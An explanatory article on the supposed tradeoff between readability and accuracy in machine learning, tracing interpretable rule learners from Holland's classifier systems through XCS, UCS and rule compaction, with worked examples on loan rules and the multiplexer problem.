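# Interpretable-by-Construction Learners and the Tradeoff Between Readability and Performance

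## What makes a learned model readable, and what is the claimed tradeoff?

In machine learning, a program works out a procedure from examples or from trial and error, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The result is a learned model, which takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as "grant" or "deny". A learned model is readable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output by reading the model itself with reasonable effort. Some models are readable, but most of the powerful ones are not. For about fifty years, researchers have built learners whose models are meant to be readable from the start. For much of that time, other researchers have claimed that making models readable makes them perform worse.

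### Rules, trees, networks and policies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a small model for turning down loan applicants. (A "trade" in credit reporting is an account with a lender.) The model denies the loan if any of these lines is true:

- the credit history is too short, and there is at least one bad past trade;
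- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency, and a high percentage of the trades are delinquent.

Each line is a rule with one or more conditions and a decision that applies when all of them hold. This model has three rules and five conditions.

A decision tree arranges such conditions as questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which is a decision. One tree that makes the same decisions as the three rules starts with the question about four bad trades and has seven questions and eight leaves. It is bigger than the rule set because the two questions about delinquency have to appear on two separate branches, but deciding on any applicant takes at most five questions.

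A neural network multiplies the numbers in a loan application by learned weights, adds them up, passes the totals through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past loans. Anyone can print the weights, which may number from thousands to many billions, but a single weight rarely means anything a loan officer would recognise.

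Now suppose the lender's program also manages the loan after granting it, and each month chooses whether to wait, send a reminder or offer a new repayment schedule. The mapping from its observations to its actions is called a policy. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (such as the amount repaid), and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. A policy can be a set of rules, a tree or a network. In any of these forms, it is harder to read than a single decision because each action changes what the program observes next, so a person who can follow every monthly choice may still not foresee where the borrower ends up after a year.

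### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates definitions from thirteen works, some of which treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms while others distinguish them sharply. The distinction that matters most here is between two ways of getting an account of a model.

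A model is interpretable by construction if its designers restricted its form so that people can read the trained model directly, as with the loan rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that nobody can read directly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a post-hoc system in which a reinforcement learner chooses the actions and a second model produces sentences about the learner's strategy. The designers trained the second model to match what human players had said about their own play, so its sentences can be plausible without describing how the learner decides.

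Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Such explanations may still be useful despite being imperfect. Lipton sees an advantage in the fact that they don't affect the original model's performance, but warns that people can end up optimising them to placate the audience.

Readability can also be global or local. A model is globally readable if a person can follow all of it, and locally readable if a person can follow the part that produced a particular decision. Suppose the lender's model grew to several hundred rules. Nobody could hold them all in mind, but a rejected applicant would need to see only the one rule that applied to her, and that rule would be a complete reason for the denial. Fully explaining an approval would take all several hundred rules, because an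 applicant is accepted only when no rule applies. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender ever penalises people for moving house would also need the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2018 framework, further distinguishes grasping a whole model at once from understanding it piece by piece.

### Measures, and what they miss

The simplest measure of readability is the number of rules. Rudin defends small models by citing psychological research that people can handle only about seven items at once. A list of three loan rules is well under that limit. But a short list can still be hard to read if each rule has twenty conditions. And in an ordered list, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed, so a reader has to understand the first nine rules to understand the tenth.

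Counting the conditions in each rule identifies rules that are too long, but not models with too many rules. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a very large number of simple rules also makes a decision too hard to work out in one's head. Neither count measures whether the conditions are meaningful to a reader. "At least four bad past trades" is easy to understand, but a condition on a quantity that an earlier program computed from forty other quantities also counts as one condition. Even familiar quantities can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) for the risk of flu, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

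The usual measures of a tree's readability are its total number of nodes or leaves and its depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path from top to bottom. A tree of yes-or-no questions with depth $d$ can have up to $2^d$ leaves, so a depth of 5 allows 32 leaves and a depth of 10 allows 1,024. Even in the deeper tree, any one applicant's path has at most ten questions. Depth therefore tracks local readability, while the leaf count is the better guide to global readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them readable, which works as long as the cap is low.

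All of these are stand-ins for what a reader can do. Lipton's more direct standard, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human patience and memory vary only within limits. No type of model is inherently readable by this standard, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

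Simulatability has no agreed test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes two that researchers have used. One measures how far a person's estimate of a model's output is from the actual output, and the other measures the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answer correctly. Scores on either test depend on who the readers are. A good score also shows only that people can work out the output, and in some experiments people who could follow a model's predictions better did not make better decisions with it.

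Fidelity applies when a simple model stands in for a complex one, and it is the share of cases where the two give the same output. Rudin objects that at 90% fidelity, one explanation in ten is wrong and the reader cannot tell which. High fidelity can also be misleading. If a network approves 95 of every 100 loans, a one-line model that approves every loan has 95% fidelity and explains nothing. Two models can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin considers a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well while misdescribing how the original model makes them.

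### The tradeoff as a frontier

Stated loosely, the tradeoff is that readable models are less accurate. It can be stated more carefully for a given kind of model and measure of size, such as trees and their number of leaves. Let $A(k)$ be the highest accuracy on new cases that any tree with at most $k$ leaves can reach. The curve of $A(k)$ against $k$ is called the frontier.

The frontier cannot fall as $k$ grows, because every tree with at most five leaves is also a tree with at most six. The appliedAI Institute's 2023 seminar slides, *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*, make the same point in terms of error, stating that if the readable models form a subset of a larger class, the lowest error in the subset cannot be lower than the lowest error in the whole class.

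Real learners do not get to pick the best model, however. They pick one on the strength of limited data. Write $R$ for a model's error rate on new cases, $\hat f_I$ for the model a learner picks from the readable class and $\hat f$ for the one it picks from the full class, with $R_I^*$ and $R^*$ for the lowest possible errors in each. Then

$$R(\hat f_I) - R(\hat f) = \big(R_I^* - R^*\big) + \Big[\big(R(\hat f_I) - R_I^*\big) - \big(R(\hat f) - R^*\big)\Big].$$

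The first term is how much the restriction to readable models lowers the best achievable performance, and it is never negative. The second is the difference between the two learners in how far each falls short of the best model in its class. It can be negative because a small class offers fewer ways to fit noise, so the readable model may perform better on a modest dataset.

There is also the matter of finding good small models at all. Rudin writes the task as minimising

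$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a point on the frontier as measured on the training data. Solving this optimization problem exactly is computationally hard, and older algorithms instead add conditions one at a time and then prune. According to Rudin, they may produce 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. A curve drawn from such trees lies below the true frontier at the readable end, so the tradeoff looks steeper than it is.

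People who speak of "the tradeoff" usually treat three claims as one. Suppose, for example, that a three-rule model classifies 80% of loan applicants correctly, a thirty-rule model 82%, and the best model of any size 82.5%.

One claim is that the frontier slopes. Here it does, and on most tasks it will at least a little.

Another claim is that giving up readability greatly improves performance on tasks that matter. In the example, moving from thirty rules to an unreadable model adds only half a point. Whether real tasks look like this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for loans, X-rays and robot control.

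The last claim is that a complex model is therefore needed. Showing that accuracy falls steeply as models become more readable is not enough to establish this. Better-chosen inputs might make the readable models more accurate, and even where they do not, somebody has to judge that the extra accuracy is worth more than being able to read the model. An extra half a point of accuracy over ten million loans may well be worth more. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, use the word "trade-off" only for cases where the two goods cannot be had together and neither option is clearly better. For AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, they think accuracy is plainly the better option for now, so there is no hard choice to make.

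Grote and Buchholz also know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. This is compatible with the subset argument, which shows only that the best achievable accuracy cannot fall as the class of allowed models grows. The argument also applies only if "readable" means belonging to a restricted class of models.

### Where the claim came from

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the classic statement of the tradeoff. It describes one culture that assumed a simple equation behind the data and drew conclusions from it, and another, Breiman's own, that treated nature as a black box and judged a model by how well it predicted. Breiman had helped to invent CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and liked how readable the trees were. When Breiman showed Colorado judges a large tree of the causes of delay in criminal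 trials, one judge was overheard saying that the tree had confirmed a suspicion about a particular district.

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which grow many trees with some randomness and let them vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for predicting diabetes. Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the "Occam dilemma" and advised pursuing accuracy first, then trying to understand the model. His results support a narrower claim, because they compare forests only with trees from one algorithm, and even there the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

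Fifteen years later, the claim appeared as a chart. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was launching a programme on explainable AI, and its manager, David Gunning, presented the chart in his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). It plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. The slides mark the explainability axis as "notional". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. But the programme aimed to find techniques that did better than those on the chart, so its managers are unlikely to have thought the existing tradeoff was fixed.

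In a 2018 paper, Rudin objects that no data produced the chart, that its axes have no units, and that a fair comparison would not set a 1984 tree algorithm against a 2018 deep network. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a tradeoff, and says that for structured data with meaningful features the difference is often insignificant. The paper's best-known example is a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and prior offences. On data from one Florida county, it did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors. This reflects poorly on COMPAS but is weak evidence about the tradeoff, because Rudin also says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it might be perfectly readable if its owners published it.

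Reading a model can help people make it more accurate. Working on electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them helped far more than changing the algorithm. On this account, the tradeoff between readability and accuracy is not fixed, because readable models can help people improve the data.

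Rudin also gives a reason to expect good simple models, based on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, links this to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. Noise makes complicated models generalise worse, which leads the analyst to choose a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models are about equally good. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate the complex ones well.

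Loan defaults are noisy in this sense, but whether a photograph contains a chair is not. Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, so the latest form of the denial is mainly a claim that the tradeoff is not steep on noisy problems. On this reading, Breiman saw a tradeoff because the simple models available in 2001 were linear equations and trees that no computer of the time could properly optimise.

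### Three tests

A learner built to be readable counts as evidence against the tradeoff only if it meets three conditions. The model must stay small enough to read as its task grows, it must perform well compared with the best unreadable alternative on the same task, and its readable part must be what determines its decisions.

The last of these is easy to forget with a set of loan rules, because the rules are the whole model. Many designs instead combine a readable part with a network that handles whatever the readable part cannot. A lender could print three sensible rules on every letter while an unprinted score decided the cases. The rules would be short and the system might be very accurate, but reading the rules would tell the applicant nothing about why she was turned down.

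## How does a learning classifier system learn its rules?

A learning classifier system keeps a population of if-then rules, scores each rule by how useful it has been, and breeds new rules from those that score well. John Holland proposed the idea in 1976 and built the first working version, CS-1, with Judith Reitman in 1978. Because the rules themselves make the decisions, what the system learns ought to be relatively easy to read. Its readability depends on how the system scores rules and how it combines several of them into one decision, and both changed considerably between 1978 and 1995.

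### Holland's design

The system receives its input as a string of bits. For the lender's program, three bits might record whether the borrower missed last month's payment, has another loan, and has answered a reminder. A rule's condition is a string of the same length made of 0, 1 and #, where # means "don't care". The condition 1#0 covers every borrower who missed the payment and has not answered the reminder, with or without another loan. A rule's specificity is the share of positions that are not #, so a rule with this condition has a specificity of two thirds.

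CS-1 learned a maze with seven locations and two possible moves. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes how each rule carried a prediction of the reward it would bring, and how rules whose predictions were too high were heavily downgraded. The program always started in the middle and had to keep going left or right depending on an internal value, so two general rules were enough. Keeping many more was difficult because breeding tended to fill the population with copies of a single rule. CS-1 avoided this only by breeding the rules for each move separately.

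Holland revised the design in 1980, and the revision became the standard for years. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The system puts the current input on a message list, a small working memory that also holds strings its rules posted on the previous cycle.
2. It finds every rule whose condition matches something on the list.
3. Each matching rule makes a bid, $\beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength}$, where strength is the rule's running score and $\beta$ is a constant well below one. The system draws winners at random, with chances in proportion to their bids.
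4. One winner sets the external action. Others post their own strings on the message list for the next cycle.
5. The system subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and shares the proceeds among the winners of the previous cycle. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that acted.

The last step is the bucket brigade, named after the line of people who pass water to a fire. It is meant to reward early rules that make a later success possible. Suppose three rules, A, B and C, must act in that order to earn a reward of 100. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength on every run. On the first run, A and B each give up 10 and get 10 back, while C gives up 10 and collects 100, so C rises to 190. On the second run, C bids 19, which goes to B and raises it to 109. A first gains on the third run, when its strength rises by 0.9. If the runs continue unchanged, all three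 strengths settle at 1,000, where every bid equals the reward.

A genetic algorithm, Holland's better-known invention, creates new rules. It picks two parent rules at random, favouring strong ones, cuts both conditions at the same place and swaps the ends. Crossing 0011## with 001##0 after the fourth symbol gives 0011#0 and 001###. Occasionally it changes a symbol at random. The offspring replace existing rules, mostly weak ones.

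David Goldberg applied this design to a simulated gas pipeline in 1983. His system had 60 rules and a message list of five entries, and it learned to control the inflow effectively after about 1,000 simulated days, according to Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*.

### Doubts about comprehension and scale

Richard Belew and Stephanie Forrest, in *Learning and Programming in Classifier Systems* (1988), asked whether anyone can understand how an evolving classifier system reaches its conclusions, since it stores its knowledge as bit-level rules with strengths. A rule that reads an input bit uses the meaning the designer gave that bit. But when a rule reads 0110 because another rule posted it to the message list, that string's meaning arose during evolution, and a reader has to work it out from every rule that posts or matches the string. The reader also has to consider the strengths, because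 two systems with identical rules can behave differently if their strengths differ.

Task size was also a problem. In *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*, Robertson and Riolo (1988) compared a system for ordinary computers with a parallel version they had built to make larger tasks practical. They reported that classifier systems "work well for moderately-sized tasks but break down for larger tasks". Faster hardware alone would therefore not solve the problem.

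Stewart Wilson and Goldberg reviewed the field's failures in *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989). Two of these failures concern groups of rules that have to work together. In *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (2008), Smith analyses both as problems in the market that the bids create.

One difficulty is that long chains of rules are hard to reinforce. In the example above, the first of three rules gained nothing until the third run. In a chain of twenty, it would gain nothing until the twentieth, and the genetic algorithm might delete it before then. Smith finds that changes in what a late rule earns are extremely faint by the time they reach the early rules. Wilson had already warned in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* that the bucket brigade might not adequately reinforce long sequences, and had suggested organising behaviour into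 modules to keep each chain short.

In a default hierarchy, a general rule handles the ordinary cases and a more specific rule overrides it for exceptions. People write rules this way because it takes far fewer of them. Suppose a default rule is right in 90 situations out of 100, an exception rule is right in the other ten, and a correct action earns a reward of 100. Smith shows that in a steady state each rule's bid equals its average return. If the exception rule always wins its ten cases, the default rule acts only where it is right, so its average return rises to 100 and it bids as much as the exception rule. It then takes about half of the exceptional cases and gets them wrong. Its average return falls only to about 95, so it keeps taking nearly half of them. Factoring specificity into the bid does not help for long, because the general rule builds up strength until its bid again matches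 its average return.

This is bad news for readability in particular. Default hierarchies were the design's route to short rule sets, and the scoring scheme undermined them.

### Wilson's simplification

In 1994 Wilson published a stripped-down "zeroth-level" system, ZCS, that in Wilson's words keeps much of Holland's framework but "simplifies it to increase understandability and performance". It has no message list and no bidding. The rules that match the current input form the match set, written $[M]$. ZCS draws one of them at random in proportion to strength and takes its action. All the rules in $[M]$ that recommend the same action form the action set $[A]$, and they share credit for what happens next. If $S$ is the total strength of an action set, $r$ the immediate reward and $[A]'$ the action set on the following step, then

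$$S([A]) \leftarrow S([A]) + \beta\,\big(r + \gamma\, S([A]') - S([A])\big).$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a final reward of 1,000 is worth 900 one step earlier and 810 the step before that, so shorter routes to the reward score higher. ZCS also reduces the strength of matching rules that recommended some other action. When no rule matches, or the matching rules are weak, ZCS creates a new one through a process called covering. It copies the input, replaces some bits with #, and attaches a random action.

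Removing the message list made each rule easier to read, because every condition now refers only to the input. It also removed the system's memory. Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* notes that ZCS's successor has no memory either. A system without memory cannot distinguish two places in a maze that look identical but call for different moves.

Wilson's results with ZCS were good but not optimal. Bull reports that later work reached optimal performance on several test problems, though ZCS was sensitive to its settings. ZCS also still bred rules according to the reward they brought in. A rule that earns 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise averages 500, so breeding by payoff favours it over a rule that is always right in a situation where the best available reward is 300.

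### The six-bit multiplexer

Researchers most often demonstrate the remedy on the six-bit multiplexer problem. The first two bits of the input are an address that selects one of the other four, the data bits, as the answer. For the input 001010, the address 00 selects the first data bit, which is 1, so the correct answer is 1.

There are 64 inputs and 1,458 possible rules ($3^6$ conditions with two actions each). Eight rules solve the problem completely:

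| Address | Deciding bit | Rule if that bit is 0 | Rule if that bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | third | 000### → 0 | 001### → 1 |
| 01 | fourth | 01#0## → 0 | 01#1## → 1 |
| 10 | fifth | 10##0# → 0 | 10##1# → 1 |
| 11 | sixth | 11###0 → 0 | 11###1 → 1 |

Each condition fixes three bits and so covers eight inputs. The eight rules together cover all 64 without overlap. A person who reads all eight can see how the function works, including that the first two bits act as an address, which no single rule shows.

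The task is hard to learn because no single bit reliably predicts the answer. For example, the rule ##1### → 1 gives the answer 1 whenever the third bit is 1. It is always right at address 00 and right half the time at the other addresses, so it is right on 20 of the 32 inputs it matches.

### XCS

Wilson's XCS (1995) changed fitness, the number used to choose which rules breed, to depend on how accurately a rule predicts its payoff, regardless of the payoff's size. This partly restored an idea from CS-1 that Holland had dropped in 1980. Bull considers its removal perhaps the most significant difference between Holland's two designs.

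Each rule $j$ carries three numbers: a predicted payoff $p_j$, an estimate $\varepsilon_j$ of how far that prediction usually misses, and a fitness $F_j$. When an input arrives, XCS forms the match set and predicts the payoff of each action $a$ as an average weighted by fitness, over the matching rules $[M]_a$ that recommend it:

$$P(a) = \frac{\sum_{j \in [M]_a} F_j\, p_j}{\sum_{j \in [M]_a} F_j}.$$

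Suppose a correct answer on the multiplexer earns a reward of 1,000, a wrong one earns 0, and the input is 001010. Midway through learning, the rule 001### → 1 might have a prediction of 1,000 and a fitness of 0.8, while ##1### → 1 has a prediction of 625 and a fitness of 0.05. The fitness-weighted prediction for answering 1 is about 978, compared with a plain average of 812.5.

While learning, XCS typically picks a random action half the time and the action with the highest prediction otherwise. The rules that recommended the chosen action form the action set. XCS then computes a target $T$. On the multiplexer, $T$ is just the reward. On tasks with several steps, it is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest prediction on the next step, as in Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Every rule in the action set gets these updates, in this order:

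$$\varepsilon_j \leftarrow \varepsilon_j + \beta\,\big(|T - p_j| - \varepsilon_j\big)$$

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \beta\,(T - p_j)$$

$$\kappa_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_0 \\ \alpha\,(\varepsilon_0/\varepsilon_j)^{\nu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$F_j \leftarrow F_j + \beta\left(\frac{\kappa_j}{\sum_{i \in [A]} \kappa_i} - F_j\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, $\varepsilon_0$ is the error XCS tolerates, and $\kappa_j$ is the rule's accuracy. The power law above for accuracy is the form Bull gives, while Wilson's 1995 paper used an exponential curve. For a rule's first few updates, XCS uses plain averages so the early values settle faster.

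Consider a rule with a predicted payoff of $p = 500$ and an error estimate of $\varepsilon = 100$. If it receives a payoff of 1,000 and the learning rate is $\beta = 0.2$, its prediction rises to $p = 600$ and its error to $\varepsilon = 180$. The error rises at first because the prediction was far off. If the rule keeps receiving 1,000, its prediction approaches that value and its error shrinks towards zero.

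Accuracy falls steeply once a rule's error exceeds the tolerance $\varepsilon_0$. With common settings of $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$, a rule whose error is 20 has an accuracy of about 0.003, against 1 for a rule within tolerance. The rule ##1### → 1 settles at a prediction of 625 with an average error of about 469. Its accuracy is therefore below one billionth, so it almost never breeds and has almost no weight in the vote.

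XCS favours general rules because its genetic algorithm picks both parents from one action set but deletes rules from the whole population. Selecting for accuracy alone would not be enough, since 64 rules with no #, each matching one input, could also be perfectly accurate. For example, the rules 001### → 1 and 0011## → 1 are both always right, so they gain equally whenever they are in an action set together. But the first matches eight inputs and the second only four, so the first gets about twice as many chances to breed and displaces the second over time. Wilson called this the generalization hypothesis.

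Bull recounts that Butz and colleagues later quantified this pressure. If the average specificity of a random population is $s$, the average specificity within an action set is about $s/(2-s)$, because a specified bit matches a random input half the time and a # always does. A population with a specificity of two thirds therefore has action sets with a specificity of one half, and the parents are on average more general than the population. Mutation and the penalty on inaccurate rules counteract this by increasing specificity. Butz also showed that XCS can, with high probability, learn one class of problems in polynomial time. This is a subclass of the problems whose answer is "yes" when at least one of several short conditions holds.

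Wilson later added subsumption, which removes some redundant rules during learning. If a rule has proved accurate over enough trials, and another rule with the same action matches only a subset of its inputs, XCS deletes the narrower rule and adds one to a count on the broader rule. For example, 001### → 1 can subsume 0011## → 1. It cannot subsume 0#11## → 1 because that rule, which is also always right, matches some inputs at address 01 as well. Neither rule covers all of the other's inputs, so subsumption keeps both. Researchers developed compaction, the removal of redundant rules after training, partly to deal with such cases.

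A reader of the finished rules also has to know that the error $\varepsilon$ shows whether a rule is reliable, while fitness shows how much weight it gets in the decision. Lanzi, a researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, pointed out that fitness in XCS is relative to the other rules in the same situation. A rule that is alone there has high fitness even if its predictions are poor. Where several rules overlap and disagree, the reader has to compute the weighted average to follow a decision, which is more work than finding the one rule that applied.

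### Eight rules or sixteen

Besides the eight rules in the table, XCS keeps eight more with the same conditions and the opposite actions, such as 001### → 0. That rule's action is always wrong, so it always receives the payoff of 0 that it predicts. XCS therefore treats it as perfectly accurate, just like 001### → 1. A system that bred rules by payoff would eliminate it.

This follows from what XCS is meant to learn. The tutorial slides *The XCS Learning Classifier System* (2005) give its goal as a complete, accurate and maximally general map of the rewards, including the reward for doing the wrong thing. Bull notes that the full map gave XCS an advantage on some tasks that changed during learning. But half of the sixteen rules are redundant for a person who only wants to know how the multiplexer works. On a task with ten possible answers, XCS could store far more wrong answers than right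 ones.

*Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems* introduced a variant, UCS, for tasks where the correct answer is available during training. UCS keeps only the rules for the best action, and on the multiplexer there are eight of them. According to Bull, UCS learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks, but XCS did better on a few real datasets.

### Breeding single rules or whole rule sets

All the systems described so far are Michigan-style, meaning that the genetic algorithm breeds single rules and the whole population is the solution. Pittsburgh-style systems, which began with Stephen Smith's work in 1980, breed complete rule sets that compete with one another. Each style is named after the university where it started.

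An algorithm that breeds single rules scores each rule individually, but people want a good set of rules. Hayashi and Suematsu, in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs*, observe that collecting the strongest rules need not give the best set, since a strong rule may owe its payoff to weak rules that create the conditions for it. A Pittsburgh-style system avoids this problem by scoring whole sets, but it has to test each candidate set at length.

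Hayashi and Suematsu's system evolves whole rule sets and also adjusts the actions of the rules within each one. They tested it on a small world with 16 states. The designer fixes the number of rules in advance, and they found that four were enough for the best possible performance. In the evolved set, one rule covered state 5, one covered state 10, one covered the four states whose number ends in 11 in binary, and a default rule covered everything else. This default hierarchy is stable because the system always applies the most specific matching rule, so the default rule never competes with the more specific rules. Learning the rules took a lot of computation for a world of 16 states. The system tried each of ten rule sets for at least 10,000 steps per generation over 40 generations, or roughly four million steps in total.

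On a harder task, finding food in a grid with 16-bit observations, their first attempt failed because the evolved conditions rarely matched an observation and the default rule took over. They then used more # symbols and raised the number of rules to 100. Only 92 different observations occur in the grid, so the rule set was longer than a table with one entry per observation.

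## Did classifier systems' rule sets stay readable as problems grew?

Researchers can scale up the six-bit multiplexer, which eight rules solve, by adding address bits. With $k$ address bits there are $2^k$ data bits, so the input has $k + 2^k$ bits. A complete solution needs two correct rules per address, or $2 \cdot 2^k$ in all. Ryan Urbanowicz and Jason Moore's ExSTraCS 2.0 (2015), a later relative of UCS, solved the 135-bit version, which has seven address bits. That version has about $4 \times 10^{40}$ possible inputs, but 256 rules with eight conditions each cover all of them.

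No one can hold 256 rules in mind, but these are so regular that a reader who has gone through a dozen could write out the rest. This is the best case for rule sets staying readable as tasks grow, and it depends on two unusual features of the multiplexer. Only $k + 1$ bits matter for any one input, and the inputs that share an answer fall into large blocks that conditions made of 0, 1 and # can describe exactly.

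A majority vote among 11 bits can be described in one short English sentence, but it takes 924 if-then rules. A rule that is always right has to fix at least six bits at the same value, and there are 462 ways to choose six bits out of 11. Each of the two answers needs all 462 rules, because an input with exactly six 1s matches only one of them, as does an input with exactly six 0s. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, needs even more rules. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so every rule has to fix every bit, and the rule set needs one rule for each possible input.

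Learners also tend to end up with far more rules than a problem requires, even when they solve it well. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a 20-input multiplexer whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In the usual set-up, each number counts as a 1 above the halfway point and a 0 below it, and 32 rules are enough. After 300 passes through the training data, UCS was 97% accurate on new inputs with 1,642 rules. β4-UCS, the system the paper proposes, did about as well with 1,476.

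### The worst case

When inputs are numbers, a rule's condition is usually a set of intervals, such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000 and age between 30 and 45". Each rule then covers a box in the space of possible inputs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2026) describes how the number of boxes grows when the right output depends jointly on all the inputs and varies finely everywhere. If each of $n$ inputs needs $m$ divisions, there are $m^n$ boxes. With five divisions, two inputs need 25 rules, five inputs need 3,125, and ten inputs need 9,765,625, which at one rule per second would take 113 days of continuous reading.

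Real data are usually easier than this, often because only a few inputs matter. ExSTraCS exploits this by directing new rules towards inputs that score as relevant in a separate analysis. That doesn't help when many inputs interact.

Other ways to reduce the number of rules tend to make each rule harder to read. Ellipsoids fit curved boundaries with fewer rules than boxes do, but a person can't check a tilted ellipsoid in ten dimensions at a glance, as they can an interval. Compressing the inputs before matching them against the rules also reduces the count, but each condition then refers to a blend of the original measurements, which has no everyday name.

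### Two thousand rules for seven hundred patients

*A New Compaction Algorithm for LCS Rules* (Kharbat, Bull and Odeh, 2012) reports that XCS produced more than 2,000 rules on average for the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, a standard test with only about 700 cases. The paper points out that a cancer specialist can't easily learn anything from that many rules. Yet the rule set was this large on a fairly easy task, for which the paper cites an accuracy of 96.4% for XCS and 95.4% for C4.5, a common decision-tree learner.

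Part of the excess comes from XCS's habit of keeping reliable rules for wrong answers as well as right ones. Much of the rest is overlap, where several rules cover the same patients in slightly different ways. Compaction tries to remove this redundancy after training. Kharbat and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Give every rule a score that rises with the number of cases it gets right and falls with the number it gets wrong.
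2. For each case in the dataset, find the matching rules and let them vote as usual.
3. From the rules that recommended the winning answer, copy the one with the highest score into the final set, unless it is already there.

The final set stays small because the method picks the same broad rules for many patients, accepting a few errors in exchange for a shorter list. Suppose a patient matches two rules, one that classifies 300 patients correctly and six incorrectly, and another that classifies 40 correctly and none incorrectly. The method picks the first rule, and will probably pick it again for many of the other 299 patients that rule gets right.

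The final sets had 36.7 rules on average and were 98.1% accurate. The new algorithm builds on an earlier one by Dixon and colleagues, which left 44 rules with 98.9% accuracy. Both accuracies are higher than the 96.4% cited for the full XCS, so they were probably measured on the same patient records used for compaction. Even so, cutting 2,000 rules to about 40 makes the set short enough that a doctor might read it.

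Kharbat and colleagues also objected that the earlier method's 44 rules still need XCS's weighted vote to reach a decision, which nobody will work out by hand for each new patient. The rules therefore have to stay in a computer, and they argue that one might as well have stored the full set from the beginning. They intended their own rules to work without a vote, but their procedure does not prevent two surviving rules from matching the same patient and disagreeing. A reader would then still need some way to choose between them.

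Compaction shrinks some populations far more than others. Martin Butz, Pier Luca Lanzi and Stewart Wilson reported in 2008 that their method shrank XCSF's populations by 90% on average with only a marginal loss of accuracy. XCSF is a version of XCS that predicts numbers, and each of its rules contains a linear formula that applies inside the rule's box. In *SupRB in the context of rule-based machine learning methods* (2023), Heider, Stegherr and colleagues also compacted XCSF's populations, but removed only about 10% of the rules.

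Heider and colleagues concluded that many of their XCSF runs had fallen into a cover-delete cycle, which helps to explain the difference. When the population is full, XCSF deletes experienced rules to make room for new ones. Some inputs then match too few rules, so XCSF creates more, which forces further deletions. Most rules in the final populations were new and existed in a single copy, although the error had stopped improving long before. Compaction works best once a few good rules have made the others redundant, and these populations never reached that point. The methods also differed, since Butz and his co-authors accepted a small loss of accuracy. The 90% figure thus applies to populations that trained well, and a user can't count on it for an arbitrary dataset.

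### Making small sets on purpose

A designer can include rule-set size in the learner's objective instead of pruning a large population. Heider and colleagues' own system, SupRB, does this by separating two tasks that XCSF performs at once.

First it looks for good individual rules. It picks a training example that the current model predicts badly, puts a box around it, and repeatedly tries random enlargements of the box. It scores each candidate by

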